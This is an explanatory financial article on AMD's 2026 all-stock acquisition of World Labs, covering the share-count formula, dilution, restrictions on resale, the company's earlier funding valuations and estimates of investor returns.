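# The terms, valuation and share-price reaction of AMD's purchase of World Labs

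## What did AMD agree to buy, and when did the deal close?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a US chip designer, announced on 28 September 2026 that it would buy World Labs, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. The purchase closed on 13 November 2026. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who ran World Labs, became AMD's chief scientist.

### The two companies

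AMD designs processors, which other firms manufacture. It sells CPUs, the main general-purpose processors in PCs and servers, and GPUs, which do many calculations at once and so suit training and running AI models. Data centre operators are its largest source of revenue. In CPUs, AMD is no longer overshadowed by its old rival Intel. In AI chips it is still a distant second to Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026), and its market value was roughly $1 trillion in late September, after its shares had almost tripled during the year, compared with more than $5 trillion for Nvidia.

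World Labs had about 70 employees. Li started it in early 2024 with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall, as Dina reported in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (2026). World Labs also lists Christoph Lassner as a founder. Li is a Stanford researcher best known for ImageNet, a huge image database that helped make modern deep learning possible.

World Labs builds world models, AI models that generate or predict three-dimensional scenes and how they change. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, contrasted them with the large language models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which learn from text. World models learn from video and similar data, and are meant to capture how things behave in space, such as how a ball bounces. Developers hope to use them in robots and self-driving cars.

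World Labs' Marble turns text, images, video or a rough 3D layout into a virtual world that users can move around in and that stays the same when they return to a spot. The company opened it to everyone on 12 November 2025 and gave software developers direct access in January 2026. Its newer model, Atlas, predicts what a scene would look like from camera positions that the original pictures do not cover. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the company introduced Atlas on 1 September 2026, four weeks before the AMD announcement, and released it on 12 November, the day before the deal closed. Atlas was therefore not yet on general release when AMD agreed to the price.

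The 70 also include the staff of SceniX, a robotics start-up that World Labs had bought in July 2026. SceniX's software trains robots inside realistic virtual worlds.

### From partnership to closing

AMD had already worked with World Labs and invested in it. In 2025, the two companies began what World Labs (2026) described as a "deep technical partnership", at first to make World Labs' models train and run more efficiently on AMD's GPUs. AMD's venture arm wrote in a March 2026 post, *Investing in World Labs* (2026), that it had invested in the company's Series B funding round and again in the latest one. Nvidia was also an investor.

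AMD and World Labs signed a definitive agreement, a binding contract with a price and closing conditions, on Saturday 26 September 2026 and announced it the following Monday. Nasdaq, where AMD's shares trade, ends its regular session at 4 p.m. in New York. Holloway (2026), in *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2bn*, published at 4:29 p.m., and Oreskovic, writing at 5:56 p.m., both reported that the shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading. The first full session in which investors could respond was therefore Tuesday 29 September.

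AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion, all in stock, and both companies expected the deal to close by the end of 2026. Li would become an executive vice president and chief scientist at AMD, reporting directly to Lisa Su, its chair and chief executive. Johnson and Mildenhall would continue to lead the World Labs team with her. According to *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026), AMD presented the purchase as a way to design hardware, software and systems around the needs of new AI models.

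AMD's purchase of World Labs closed on Friday 13 November, 48 days after the signing. That date comes from AMD's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as reported by the Korean reporter 권 (2026) in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*. AMD announced the completion on Monday 16 November, which someone reading only the press coverage could mistake for the closing date.

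World Labs said the deal was subject to "regulatory approvals and other customary closing conditions", but neither company publicly named a regulator, so it is not fully clear what had to happen in the 48 days before closing. A US purchase of this size usually falls under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, an antitrust law that requires both sides to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. If the agencies let that period expire, the companies may close without formal approval. An in-depth investigation usually takes many months, so the quick closing suggests that the agencies did not open one.

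There is no sign that any regulator objected; 권, Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) and EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reported no objection. AMD's shareholders probably did not vote on the deal. Nasdaq generally requires a vote when a company pays for a purchase with new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares, and AMD's new shares came to less than 1%.

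### The financial ideas

In an all-stock deal, the sellers receive the buyer's shares instead of cash. For example, a company whose shares trade at $10 could buy a workshop for $500 by issuing 50 new shares to the workshop's owners. If the share price then fell to $9, the owners' shares would be worth $450. World Labs' owners took on the same kind of exposure to AMD's share price.

Market capitalisation is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. The imaginary buyer started with a market capitalisation of $10,000 (1,000 × $10). AMD (2026) reported 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January 2026, so at an illustrative price of $600 its market capitalisation would be about $978 billion, close to the trillion-dollar figure in the September press. The $8.2 billion price was high for a company of 70 people, but it is only a little over 0.8% of that market capitalisation.

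Dilution is the fall in each existing shareholder's percentage of a company when the company issues new shares. Before the workshop deal, someone who owned 100 of the buyer's 1,000 shares held 10%. After it, that person still has 100 shares, but out of 1,050, which is about 9.5%.

The half-percentage-point drop in ownership does not by itself lose existing holders any money, because the company now owns a workshop as well. If the workshop is worth $500, the enlarged company is worth $10,500, and each of its 1,050 shares is still worth $10. If the workshop is worth only $290, the company is worth $10,290 and each share is worth $9.80. Existing holders lose money when the company pays too much. The distinction between dilution and overpayment matters for AMD because people can easily blame dilution whenever a buyer's shares fall after an all-stock deal.

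Private companies have no daily share price, so their valuations come from funding rounds. A post-money valuation is the value a round puts on the company, including the new money. If investors pay $20 million for one-fifth of a start-up, its post-money valuation is $100 million, and its pre-money valuation, the value before the investment, is $80 million. The $100 million is scaled up from the price paid for one-fifth of the company. AMD's $8.2 billion, by contrast, was the price of a whole company, which is one reason to be careful when comparing it with the valuation from World Labs' $1 billion fundraising in February 2026.

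Form 8-K is the report that a US listed company files with the SEC after a major event, without waiting for its next quarterly or annual report. Numbered items in the form identify the kind of event, according to Boardroom Alpha, a service that tracks company filings. Item 1.01 covers a material agreement, for instance, and item 5.02 covers the arrival or departure of directors and senior executives. The form is normally due within four business days of the event. For a reportable agreement signed on Saturday 26 September 2026, the count would begin on Monday the 28th and end on Thursday 1 October. For an event on Friday 13 November, the last day would be Thursday the 19th. The SEC prescribes what goes under each item of an 8-K, whereas a company can word a press release much as it likes, within the law on misleading investors. If a news report and a filing disagree on a date or a number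 of shares, the filing is the better guide.

### What was still open in September

On the evening of 28 September, investors knew the approximate dollar price, the form of payment, Li's future post and the year-end target for closing. The exact closing date was still uncertain, as was whether regulators would delay the deal. No one knew how many shares AMD would issue, because the companies had left the number open until closing.

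When the deal closed on 13 November, AMD issued 14,978,322 common shares to World Labs' holders, according to the filing 권 cited, and Li took up the post at AMD. September articles that describe the share count as undetermined were correct at the time but are now out of date. In mid-November, Evertiq and 권 both still put the deal at about $8.2 billion, the same figure as at the announcement, although AMD's share price had moved in the seven weeks between. Whether the shares were worth $8.2 billion at closing depends on how the agreement converted dollars into shares.

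## How was the number of AMD shares worked out?

AMD and World Labs agreed on the purchase price in dollars and let the number of shares depend on AMD's share price shortly before closing. Under the reported formula, AMD divided the purchase price by the average of its daily volume-weighted average price (VWAP) over the ten trading days ending on the second trading day before closing. This produced 14,978,322 shares, or one for roughly every $547 of the announced $8.2 billion.

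### The formula step by step

A VWAP is the average price of a share over a period, with each trade weighted by its size. Suppose investors buy 100 shares at $10 and 300 shares at $12 on one day. They pay $4,600 for 400 shares, so the VWAP is $11.50. The plain average of the two prices is only $11, because it gives the small trade as much weight as the large one.

AMD's formula averages ten daily VWAPs, so a quiet day counts as much as a busy one. If only 100 of the imaginary shares trade the next day, at $10.50, the average of the two daily VWAPs is $11.00, while pooling all the trades from both days would give $11.30. The two results are usually closer than that, but contracts still specify which method applies because small differences can be worth a lot in a deal this large. A one-cent change in the average would have changed the World Labs count by about 270 shares, worth around $150,000.

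The ten trading days ran from Thursday 29 October to Wednesday 11 November, the second trading day before the closing on Friday 13 November. AMD's share price on 12 and 13 November therefore had no effect on the number of shares.

Averaging the share price over two weeks protects both sides from an unusual price on a single day. It also makes the result harder to manipulate, because moving the average much would require moving the price for days. Ending the averaging period shortly before the deal closes gives the companies time to calculate the number of shares and allot them.

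AMD had agreed to receive shares under a very similar formula a year earlier. In May 2025 it agreed to sell ZT Group Int'l, a server-manufacturing business, to the contract manufacturer Sanmina for up to $3 billion, mostly in cash but including $150 million in Sanmina shares. According to an AMD filing, the number of shares was $150 million divided by a price based on Sanmina's daily VWAPs over the five trading days ending on the second trading day before closing, rounded down to a whole share.

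That sale closed on Monday 27 October 2025, so the five days ran from 17 to 23 October. AMD reported that Sanmina issued 1,151,052 shares. Dividing $150 million by that number gives about $130.32, which should be almost exactly the average price the companies used. The same calculation is less reliable for World Labs, because AMD may not have paid the whole $8.2 billion in new shares at closing.

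### Who bears a change in the share price?

AMD's purchase of World Labs was a fixed-value stock deal, which means the companies set the dollar amount first and worked out the number of shares later. In a fixed-share deal, the companies set the number of shares at signing, and the dollar value of those shares changes with the buyer's share price. The difference matters because months can pass between signing and closing, and the share price will almost certainly change in that time.

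The table compares the two for an $8.2 billion purchase, using an illustrative AMD share price of $600 at signing. For simplicity, it also assumes that the average price in the formula equals the price at closing.

| AMD's price at closing | Fixed-value deal: shares issued | Fixed-value deal: worth to sellers | Fixed-share deal: shares issued | Fixed-share deal: worth to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
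| $500 | 16.4 million | $8.2 billion | 13.7 million | $6.8 billion |
| $600 | 13.7 million | $8.2 billion | 13.7 million | $8.2 billion |
| $700 | 11.7 million | $8.2 billion | 13.7 million | $9.6 billion |

In the fixed-value deal, a fall in AMD's share price before closing hurts AMD's existing shareholders, because AMD has to issue more shares to deliver the same $8.2 billion. They benefit if the price rises. In the fixed-share deal, the sellers take the loss or gain instead.

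The actual outcome seems similar to the top row. AMD's market capitalisation was roughly $1 trillion when it announced the purchase. With about 1.63 billion shares outstanding, that puts the share price at around $613, and $8.2 billion would have bought about 13.4 million shares. AMD eventually issued nearly 15 million, or 12% more. The comparison is rough because the $1 trillion figure is rounded, but it suggests that a lower share price led AMD to issue about 1.6 million extra shares, diluting its existing holders.

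This was a small risk for AMD, because the sellers' stake in the enlarged company varies only from about 1.0% to 0.7% between the top and bottom rows of the table. The arrangement mattered more to World Labs' holders, who could agree to a price without being exposed to changes in AMD's share price before the deal closed.

In a fixed-value deal, the buyer sometimes caps the number of shares it will issue. If its share price falls far enough to reach the cap, the sellers bear the rest of the fall. Sellers may ask for a minimum number of shares, so that they keep some of the gain if the buyer's share price rises sharply. Contracts can do the same by setting a floor and a ceiling for the average share price. Many also adjust the purchase price for the target's cash, debt and deal costs at closing. 권 reported the final count from AMD's filing and mentioned no cap, floor or adjustment. That is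 weak evidence that there were none, because a short news report would probably leave out such details.

The sellers' protection wore off by about a tenth each day during the ten-day window. Suppose AMD's shares trade at $600 for the first five days and at $540 for the next five. The average is $570, so $8.2 billion converts into about 14.4 million shares. At the current price of $540, those shares are worth $7.8 billion, so the sellers have lost about 5% even though the deal nominally has a fixed value. If the price had risen halfway through the window instead, they would have gained.

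AMD's existing shareholders bore price changes up to 28 October. They shared them with World Labs' holders from 29 October to 11 November, and World Labs' holders alone bore them from 12 November onwards.

### What AMD did in earlier deals

AMD has not always offered sellers this protection. In August 2024 it agreed to buy ZT Systems, which designs and builds servers for large data centres, and it completed the purchase on 31 March 2025. It paid mostly in cash, plus 8,335,852 AMD shares. AMD worked out that number by dividing $1.125 billion by $134.9592 a share and rounding down.

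This formula looks like the World Labs one, but it had a very different effect. AMD's shares were trading at little more than $100 when the ZT purchase closed, so $134.9592 cannot have been an average from the last days before closing. It is much nearer to their price around the signing, more than seven months earlier. The shares issued for ZT were originally valued at $1.125 billion but were worth only about $860 million by closing, and ZT's owners bore that loss of nearly a quarter.

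The stock part of the ZT purchase therefore behaved like a fixed-share deal, even though the calculation began with a dollar amount. Who bears the risk depends on the date of the share price used in the formula. If the price is from around the signing, the number of shares is set from the start, but if it is from just before closing, the number can still change.

AMD's purchase of Xilinx, a designer of programmable chips, was a typical fixed-share deal. In October 2020 the companies agreed on an exchange ratio of 1.7234 AMD shares for each Xilinx share, which valued Xilinx at about $35 billion. The ratio stayed the same while AMD's share price rose, so Xilinx's shareholders received AMD shares worth about $49 billion when the deal closed in February 2022.

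A fixed ratio made more sense for Xilinx than it would have for World Labs. Xilinx's shareholders were to own about 26% of the combined company, so both groups would have a large stake in how it performed. A fixed-value deal would also have left AMD's shareholders very unsure of how much of the company they would keep, since $35 billion is about 420 million shares at $83 each but more than 580 million at $60. World Labs was so small relative to AMD that this uncertainty hardly mattered.

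### Was $547 the real average price?

Dividing $8.2 billion by 14,978,322 gives $547.46. The cents are not meaningful, because the companies gave the price only as "about" $8.2 billion. If the price was between $8.15 billion and $8.25 billion, the result is between $544 and $551.

The average price in the formula was probably lower than that, because AMD already owned part of World Labs through earlier investments and would not have needed to issue shares for that part. A merger normally cancels any shares the buyer already holds in the target, without payment. If the $8.2 billion was the value of the whole company, it included AMD's stake, even though AMD would have issued no new shares for it.

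Employee awards would have had a similar effect. Start-ups usually pay their staff partly in stock options (rights to buy shares at a set price) or in shares that employees earn over several years. A listed company that buys a start-up commonly replaces the unearned awards with awards tied to its own shares. These can count towards the announced price, although the buyer issues the shares only later, as employees earn them or exercise their options. According to 권, the 14,978,322 shares went to World Labs' existing shareholders, which is consistent with the count excluding these awards.

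The size of the effect depends on how much of the price these two items made up:

| Part of the $8.2 billion not paid in new shares at closing | Average AMD price consistent with 14,978,322 shares |
|---|---|
| None | $547 |
| 2% | $537 |
| 5% | $520 |
| 10% | $493 |

The average of AMD's ten daily VWAPs from 29 October to 11 November can be compared with $547. The further the average falls below that figure, the less of the purchase price AMD paid in new shares at closing. A cap on the number of shares or a downward adjustment to the purchase price could produce the same pattern, so the size of AMD's stake cannot be worked out from the gap alone. An average well above $547 would be harder to explain. It would mean that AMD had issued more shares than $8.2 billion required, perhaps because an adjustment had raised the purchase price.

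The $547 figure is therefore best read as the announced price per share issued, and AMD's shares may not have traded at that price.

### What were the shares worth at closing?

AMD's shares fell 8.8% on Friday 13 November, the day the deal closed, and another 5.6% on Monday 16 November. Both falls came after the averaging window ended, so AMD issued no extra shares to make up for them.

The two falls in AMD's share price reduced the value of what World Labs' holders received by 13.9%. This is less than the sum of the two percentages, 14.4%, because the second fall applied to an already lower price. With 14,978,322 shares, the holders lose about $150 million for every $10 fall in AMD's price.

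If AMD's shares closed at $547.46 on 12 November, the new shares were worth exactly $8.2 billion that day. Their value would have fallen to about $7.48 billion at the close on 13 November and $7.06 billion at the close on 16 November, a loss of about $1.14 billion in two sessions. If the price on 12 November was lower, these values were lower too, but the percentage loss was the same.

| | Illustrative AMD price | Value of 14,978,322 shares |
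|---|---|---|
| Close on 12 November | $547.46 | $8.20 billion |
| Close on 13 November, after an 8.8% fall | $499.28 | $7.48 billion |
| Close on 16 November, after a further 5.6% fall | $471.32 | $7.06 billion |

If the same falls had come in early October and lasted, they would have lowered the average in the formula, and AMD would have issued about 16% more shares. AMD's existing shareholders would then have borne the cost, which fell on the sellers only because of the timing.

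This is also why the press could still describe the purchase as an $8.2 billion deal in mid-November. That figure was the price the companies had agreed, which went into the formula unchanged, and not the market value of the shares on the day AMD announced the completion.

The total in AMD's accounts may well differ from both the announced price and the market value of the new shares. US accounting rules generally require a buyer to value the shares it pays with at their fair value on the closing date, whatever amount the contract started from. AMD therefore recorded a cost of about $49 billion for Xilinx, instead of the $35 billion announced. Under the same rules, AMD would value the new shares issued for World Labs on a date when its share price had just fallen sharply, so their recorded value could be well below $8.2 billion. AMD would add the value of the World Labs stake it already held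 and some of the value of any employee awards it took over.

### How much did the deal dilute AMD's shareholders?

AMD had 1,632 million shares outstanding on 27 June 2026, according to its second-quarter report. That was only slightly more than at the end of January. Adding the 14,978,322 new shares brings the total to about 1,647 million, ignoring any other shares AMD issued or bought back after June. The new shares are about 0.92% of the old total and 0.91% of the new one.

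An investor who owned 1% of AMD before the deal owned about 0.991% after it. To reverse this dilution, AMD could buy back as many shares as it issued. At $547 each, that would cost about $8.2 billion, and AMD would in effect have paid for World Labs in cash.

AMD had plenty of room to create the shares, since its certificate of incorporation allows 4 billion and well over 2 billion were still unissued. At the end of June, it held no treasury shares, which are shares that a company has bought back and can reissue.

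The warrants AMD has given two large customers could dilute its shareholders far more than the World Labs purchase. A warrant is a right to buy a company's new shares at a set price. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each (AMD, 2025). Meta also holds a warrant for up to 160 million shares. OpenAI could buy all 160 million of its shares for $1.6 million. At $547 a share, they would be worth about $87.5 billion.

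If OpenAI and Meta received all their shares, AMD would issue them 320 million, more than 21 times as many as it issued for World Labs. Together with the World Labs shares, this would bring AMD's total to about 1,967 million shares, of which they would hold about 16%. An investor who began with 1% of AMD would then own about 0.83%.

That outcome is far from certain, because OpenAI earns its shares in stages, tied to purchases of AMD's Instinct GPUs by OpenAI, its affiliates or other authorised buyers. AMD has to issue the shares only if those purchases happen, in which case it also gets the revenue from them. The World Labs shares, by contrast, already exist, and AMD cannot take them back just because the research disappoints. Still, anyone worried about dilution at AMD has much more reason to watch OpenAI's warrants than the World Labs shares.

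Since the World Labs deal, AMD has also completed its acquisition of Taalas, a company working on AI inference (running trained models). Any shares AMD issued for Taalas would come on top of the World Labs total.

### When can the new holders sell?

AMD issued its shares for the World Labs purchase in an unregistered private placement. US law generally requires a company to register shares with the SEC before selling them, which involves publishing detailed information for investors. A private placement is an exception for sales to a limited group instead of the general public. It saves AMD time and paperwork, but the people who receive the shares cannot immediately sell them on Nasdaq.

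Holders usually resell restricted shares under Rule 144, an SEC regulation. For a company that files regular reports, as AMD does, it lets them start selling on the open market after six months, as long as those reports are up to date. Counting from 13 November 2026, the six months end in mid-May 2027. After a year, holders who have no control over the company can sell even if its reports are not up to date.

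An executive or anyone else with control over AMD may also sell no more than 1% of the company's shares or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater, in any three months. Fei-Fei Li, as an executive vice president, would probably be subject to this limit. It would not restrict her sales, because 1% of AMD is about 16.5 million shares, more than AMD issued for the whole of World Labs. Insider-trading law and AMD's own rules on when executives may trade are likely to matter more.

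AMD could let the holders sell earlier by registering the shares for resale. Large, established companies can do this quickly because their registration statements take effect on filing. Sellers who accept unregistered shares often negotiate for registration rights. Holders may also be able to sell privately to another investor, though a buyer who takes on the same restrictions will usually want a discount.

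A lock-up, by contrast, is a contractual promise not to sell shares for a certain time, even if the law would allow the sale. Buyers often ask founders and key staff for one to keep them committed and to avoid a rush of sales. 권 reported no lock-up, but agreements with individual employees often stay private.

Without a resale registration, World Labs' holders could not have avoided the falls of 13 and 16 November by selling on Nasdaq. The deal fixed the value of their payment only until the end of the pricing window, so they would also remain exposed to AMD's share price for about six months afterwards, until May 2027. A share that its owner cannot sell for six months is also worth somewhat less than one they can sell today, so even at a market price of $547, each share would have been worth a little less than $547 in cash to the holders.

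## How far above World Labs' earlier valuations was the price?

AMD's $8.2 billion price was about eight times the $1 billion valuation that the press reported for World Labs in 2024 and about 1.6 times the $5 billion reported in early 2026, though neither multiple measures an investor's return. The second comparison is less certain because World Labs did not disclose its valuation in the February 2026 funding round.

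### The funding history

World Labs raised $230 million in 2024. The AI Track's *Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs Secures $1 Billion for Physical AI Vision* dates the round to September and puts the valuation at about $1 billion. Three venture capital firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Radical Ventures and New Enterprise Associates (NEA), led the round, according to *Foley Represents NEA as Co-Lead Investor in Funding for AI Startup*, a notice from NEA's lawyers, Foley & Lardner. Other investors included the venture arms of AMD, Nvidia, Adobe and the data company Databricks, along with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and the actor Ashton Kutcher. AMD and Nvidia had therefore both held stakes in World Labs for about two years when AMD agreed to buy the rest.

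The $230 million probably came in more than one round. AMD says it first invested in World Labs' Series B, and start-ups usually letter their main rounds in order, so there was presumably an earlier Series A. Series A investors normally pay less per share than Series B investors. The $1 billion valuation therefore probably reflects the price at the end of the 2024 fundraising, and some of the earliest backers probably invested at a lower one.

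Bloomberg News reported in January 2026 that World Labs was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $5 billion, according to Reuters' *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs Raises $1 Billion for Spatial Intelligence Development* (2026). World Labs announced the $1 billion round on 18 February. The investors included AMD, Nvidia, the design software company Autodesk, the fund manager Fidelity Management & Research Company, the Singapore internet company Sea, and Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's investment and philanthropy organisation (World Labs, 2026). Autodesk invested $200 million and became an adviser to World Labs, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026).

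World Labs does not seem to have raised another large round between 2024 and February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026) put the company's total funding before February at about $230 million, the same as the 2024 figure.

| Date | Event | Amount | Investors or buyer | Valuation | Status of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Early rounds | $230 million in all | Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures (leads); venture arms of AMD, Nvidia, Adobe and Databricks; Marc Benioff; Ashton Kutcher | About $1 billion | Reported |
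| January 2026 | Funding talks | Not final | Not final | About $5 billion | Reported, as a figure under discussion |
| 18 February 2026 | New round announced | $1 billion | AMD, Nvidia, Autodesk ($200 million), Emerson Collective, Fidelity, Sea and others | Possibly $5 billion | Not disclosed by the company |
| 28 September 2026 | Sale announced | About $8.2 billion in stock | AMD | About $8.2 billion | Disclosed |

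### How reliable is the $5 billion figure?

The valuation that investors accepted in February may have differed from the one under discussion in January. They might have bargained it down, or strong demand might have pushed it up.

*AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026), published on the day of the AMD announcement, states that the February round took place "at a $5 billion valuation" but gives no source. Deutscher may have confirmed the figure independently, or may have repeated the January figure, which was still under discussion at the time. Neither AMD's post about its investment nor the notice from Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented AMD, gives a valuation.

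World Labs' valuation could be calculated from Autodesk's $200 million investment if the percentage it bought were known. A 4% stake, for example, would mean a valuation of $5 billion. Autodesk is a listed company and publishes its accounts, but the note on stakes in private companies in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to 31 July, gives only a total for all of them, which was $392 million, up from $346 million on 31 January.

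According to the same report, Autodesk spent only $10 million on such stakes between 1 February and 31 July, so it had probably paid most or all of the $200 million before February, more than two weeks before World Labs announced the round. If so, Autodesk had agreed on a price by the end of January, the month in which Bloomberg reported the talks, which left little time for the valuation to move far from $5 billion. This modestly supports the $5 billion figure, but Autodesk may have recorded the payment elsewhere in its accounts, and other investors may have paid a different price.

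Autodesk's accounts also give a rough idea of when the value rose. Autodesk keeps a private stake at cost until there is a comparable sale of the same start-up's shares or the stake loses value. It marked up its private stakes by a total of $60 million during those six months. Even if all of that came from World Labs, a stake bought for $200 million would have gained only 30%, compared with 64% at AMD's price if the February valuation was $5 billion including the new money. So there is no sign that anyone paid close to AMD's price for World Labs shares before August.

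### Before or after the new money?

Even if the $5 billion figure is right, Deutscher did not say whether it was a pre-money or post-money valuation, and the two would differ by the $1 billion raised in the round.

If $5 billion was the post-money valuation, World Labs was worth $4 billion before the February round, and the new investors received a fifth of the company. AMD's price was then 64% above the post-money valuation. If $5 billion was the pre-money valuation, the post-money figure was $6 billion, the new investors received a sixth, and AMD's price was 37% above the post-money valuation.

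| | $5 billion was post-money | $5 billion was pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Value with the new money | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| February investors' combined share | 20% | 16.7% |
| $8.2 billion as a multiple of the post-money value | 1.64 | 1.37 |

AMD's $8.2 billion price should be compared with the post-money figure, because the purchase included whatever remained of the $1 billion that investors had put into World Labs. Using a pre-money value of $4 billion would give a multiple of 2.05, but a large part of that increase would be the investors' cash.

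It is also unclear whether the 2024 figure of $1 billion was a pre-money or post-money valuation, but this matters less. World Labs had raised a total of $230 million by then, so if the figure was pre-money, the post-money valuation was at most $1.23 billion, and AMD's price would still be at least 6.7 times as high. "About eight times" could be somewhat too high, whereas the uncertainty about the February valuation could remove nearly half of the apparent increase since then.

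### What a 2024 investor would have made

An eightfold rise in a company's valuation does not mean that its investors made eight times their money, because part of the rise is new investors' cash, and the shares they receive dilute existing shareholders.

Suppose a fund invested $10 million in World Labs in 2024 at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, for a 1% stake. Suppose also that the February 2026 round valued the company at $5 billion post-money, that World Labs issued no other shares, that the fund bought no more, and that AMD's $8.2 billion covered the whole company at the same price for every share.

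The February investors take 20% of the company, so the fund's 1% shrinks to 0.8%. At AMD's price, that stake is worth $65.6 million, or about 6.6 times what the fund invested, rather than 8.2 times.

Following the value of one share gives the same answer. Between the 2024 round and the February one, a share's value rose fourfold, as the valuation went from $1 billion to $4 billion. It rose by a further factor of 1.64 between February and the sale, for a total increase of 4 × 1.64, or 6.56 times. This calculation excludes the step from $4 billion to $5 billion because that was new money and did not make existing shares more valuable.

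The fund would probably have made less than this. Start-ups regularly issue shares and options to their staff, and World Labs may have paid for SceniX partly in its own shares. If those issues took another 10% of the company, the fund would have 0.72%, worth about $59 million. If the $1 billion was a pre-money valuation, the fund would have started with a smaller stake, perhaps as little as 0.81%, and with only the February dilution it would have made about 5.3 times its money. A Series A investor who paid less per share would have earned a higher return than any of these.

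### What a February 2026 investor would have made

An investor who joined in February was not diluted by that round, because the post-money valuation already includes the new shares. If a fund invested $100 million at a post-money valuation of $5 billion, it owned 2% of World Labs. If the company issued no more shares, that stake was worth $164 million at AMD's price, a gain of 64% in about nine months.

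If $5 billion was the pre-money valuation, the same $100 million bought a stake of only 1.67%, worth about $137 million. New shares for staff or for SceniX would have reduced both amounts.

This calculation depends much more on the undisclosed valuation than the 2024 calculation does. In the next table, the only assumption that changes is the post-money valuation in February.

| Post-money valuation in February 2026 | 2024 investor's multiple | February 2026 investor's multiple |
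|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| $5 billion | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| $6 billion | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| $7 billion | 7.0 | 1.2 |

A higher February valuation helped the 2024 investor, because World Labs could raise its $1 billion by selling a smaller stake, but it hurt the February investor, who got a smaller stake for the same money. Across the range of February valuations, the 2024 investor's multiple changes by only about 14%, while the February investor's gain falls from 105% to 17%.

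These results also depend on AMD's share price. If the shares were worth the agreed $8.2 billion at the close on 12 November, the 13.9% fall over the next two sessions cut the value of the 2024 fund's stake from $65.6 million to about $56 million, and the February fund's from $164 million to about $141 million. If the February valuation was pre-money, that fund's stake was worth about $118 million after the fall, 18% more than it invested.

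### Preferred shares

The examples assume that every World Labs share was worth the same in the sale. That may not be true, because venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares of founders and employees lack.

The most important of these in a sale is the liquidation preference, a right to receive a set amount, usually the original investment, before common shareholders receive anything. It protects investors when a company sells for little. In the usual US version, the investor must choose between taking that amount and converting to common shares for a percentage of the price. The February fund could take back its $100 million or convert and receive $164 million, so it would convert. World Labs' known funding totaled about $1.23 billion, far below what AMD paid, so an ordinary preference would not have changed how the holders divided the price.

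Participating preferred shares are more generous, because their holders get their money back and then also share in what is left. If only the February investors had such shares, they would first get back their $1 billion. The February fund would receive its $100 million plus 2% of the remaining $7.2 billion, or $244 million in total. The 2024 fund would get 0.8% of the $7.2 billion, about $58 million instead of $65.6 million. World Labs has not published the terms of its shares, but this is probably not what happened, because participating shares are uncommon in US start-ups that many investors compete to fund.

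Special rights also make a post-money valuation a rough measure. It applies the price of the newest preferred shares to every share in the company, including common shares that lack the same protection and are usually worth less. World Labs' shares may therefore have been worth less than $5 billion in total in February, even if new investors paid a price that implied $5 billion. In that case, the real increase from February to the sale was larger than 64%.

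### What changed at World Labs between the valuations?

Investors in the $1 billion round in February 2026 could judge a working product and a set of commercial partners, whereas in 2024, when World Labs had no product on general release, they had been betting mostly on the founders and their plans. By February, Marble had been available for three months and AMD was a technical partner. Lisa Su and Fei-Fei Li had appeared on stage together at the CES electronics show in January. Autodesk's investment was meant to lead to a joint research project, SiliconANGLE reported.

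After the February round, World Labs bought SceniX in July 2026 and introduced Atlas in September. According to Deutscher, Atlas can build a virtual copy of a factory or warehouse from a few photos and simulate moving objects in it, such as conveyor belts. It also supplies depth data, which helps other AI models locate objects. This brought the company closer to robotics, a market where AMD already sells chips.

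Each of these steps could have made World Labs more valuable, but the dates alone don't show how much any of them added to its value or to the price AMD paid. Part of the increase since February may come from World Labs' acquisition of SceniX. AMD was also paying for control of the company, while the February investors bought minority stakes, so the two prices would probably have differed even if World Labs had not changed.

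The Straits Times reported that AMD's share price had nearly tripled since the start of 2026, which implies that it began the year at a little over $200. At that price, World Labs' reported valuation of $5 billion at the start of the year equaled more than 20 million AMD shares. AMD issued about 15 million shares for World Labs in November, so it paid less than that valuation when both are measured in AMD shares.

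## What could justify paying $8.2 billion?

World Labs' own sales probably cannot justify the price. The better argument is that its researchers could improve AMD's chips and software. AMD is so large that a small, lasting gain would cover the cost, but nobody outside the two companies has the numbers to test this properly. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, described the purchase as AMD's second-largest ever. AMD's largest purchase, Xilinx, was much easier to value.

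### What the usual methods need

A common way to value a company is to multiply its annual revenue by a number taken from similar companies. AMD agreed to pay about $35 billion for Xilinx, roughly 11 times its annual revenue of a little over $3 billion, and investors could compare that multiple with those of other chip designers. AMD gave no revenue figure for World Labs when it announced the deal, and EconoTimes reported none when the deal closed.

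The figure may never be made public. US rules require a buyer to publish a target's audited accounts only if the target is large compared with the buyer, and the lowest threshold is 20%. World Labs cost less than 1% of AMD's market capitalisation.

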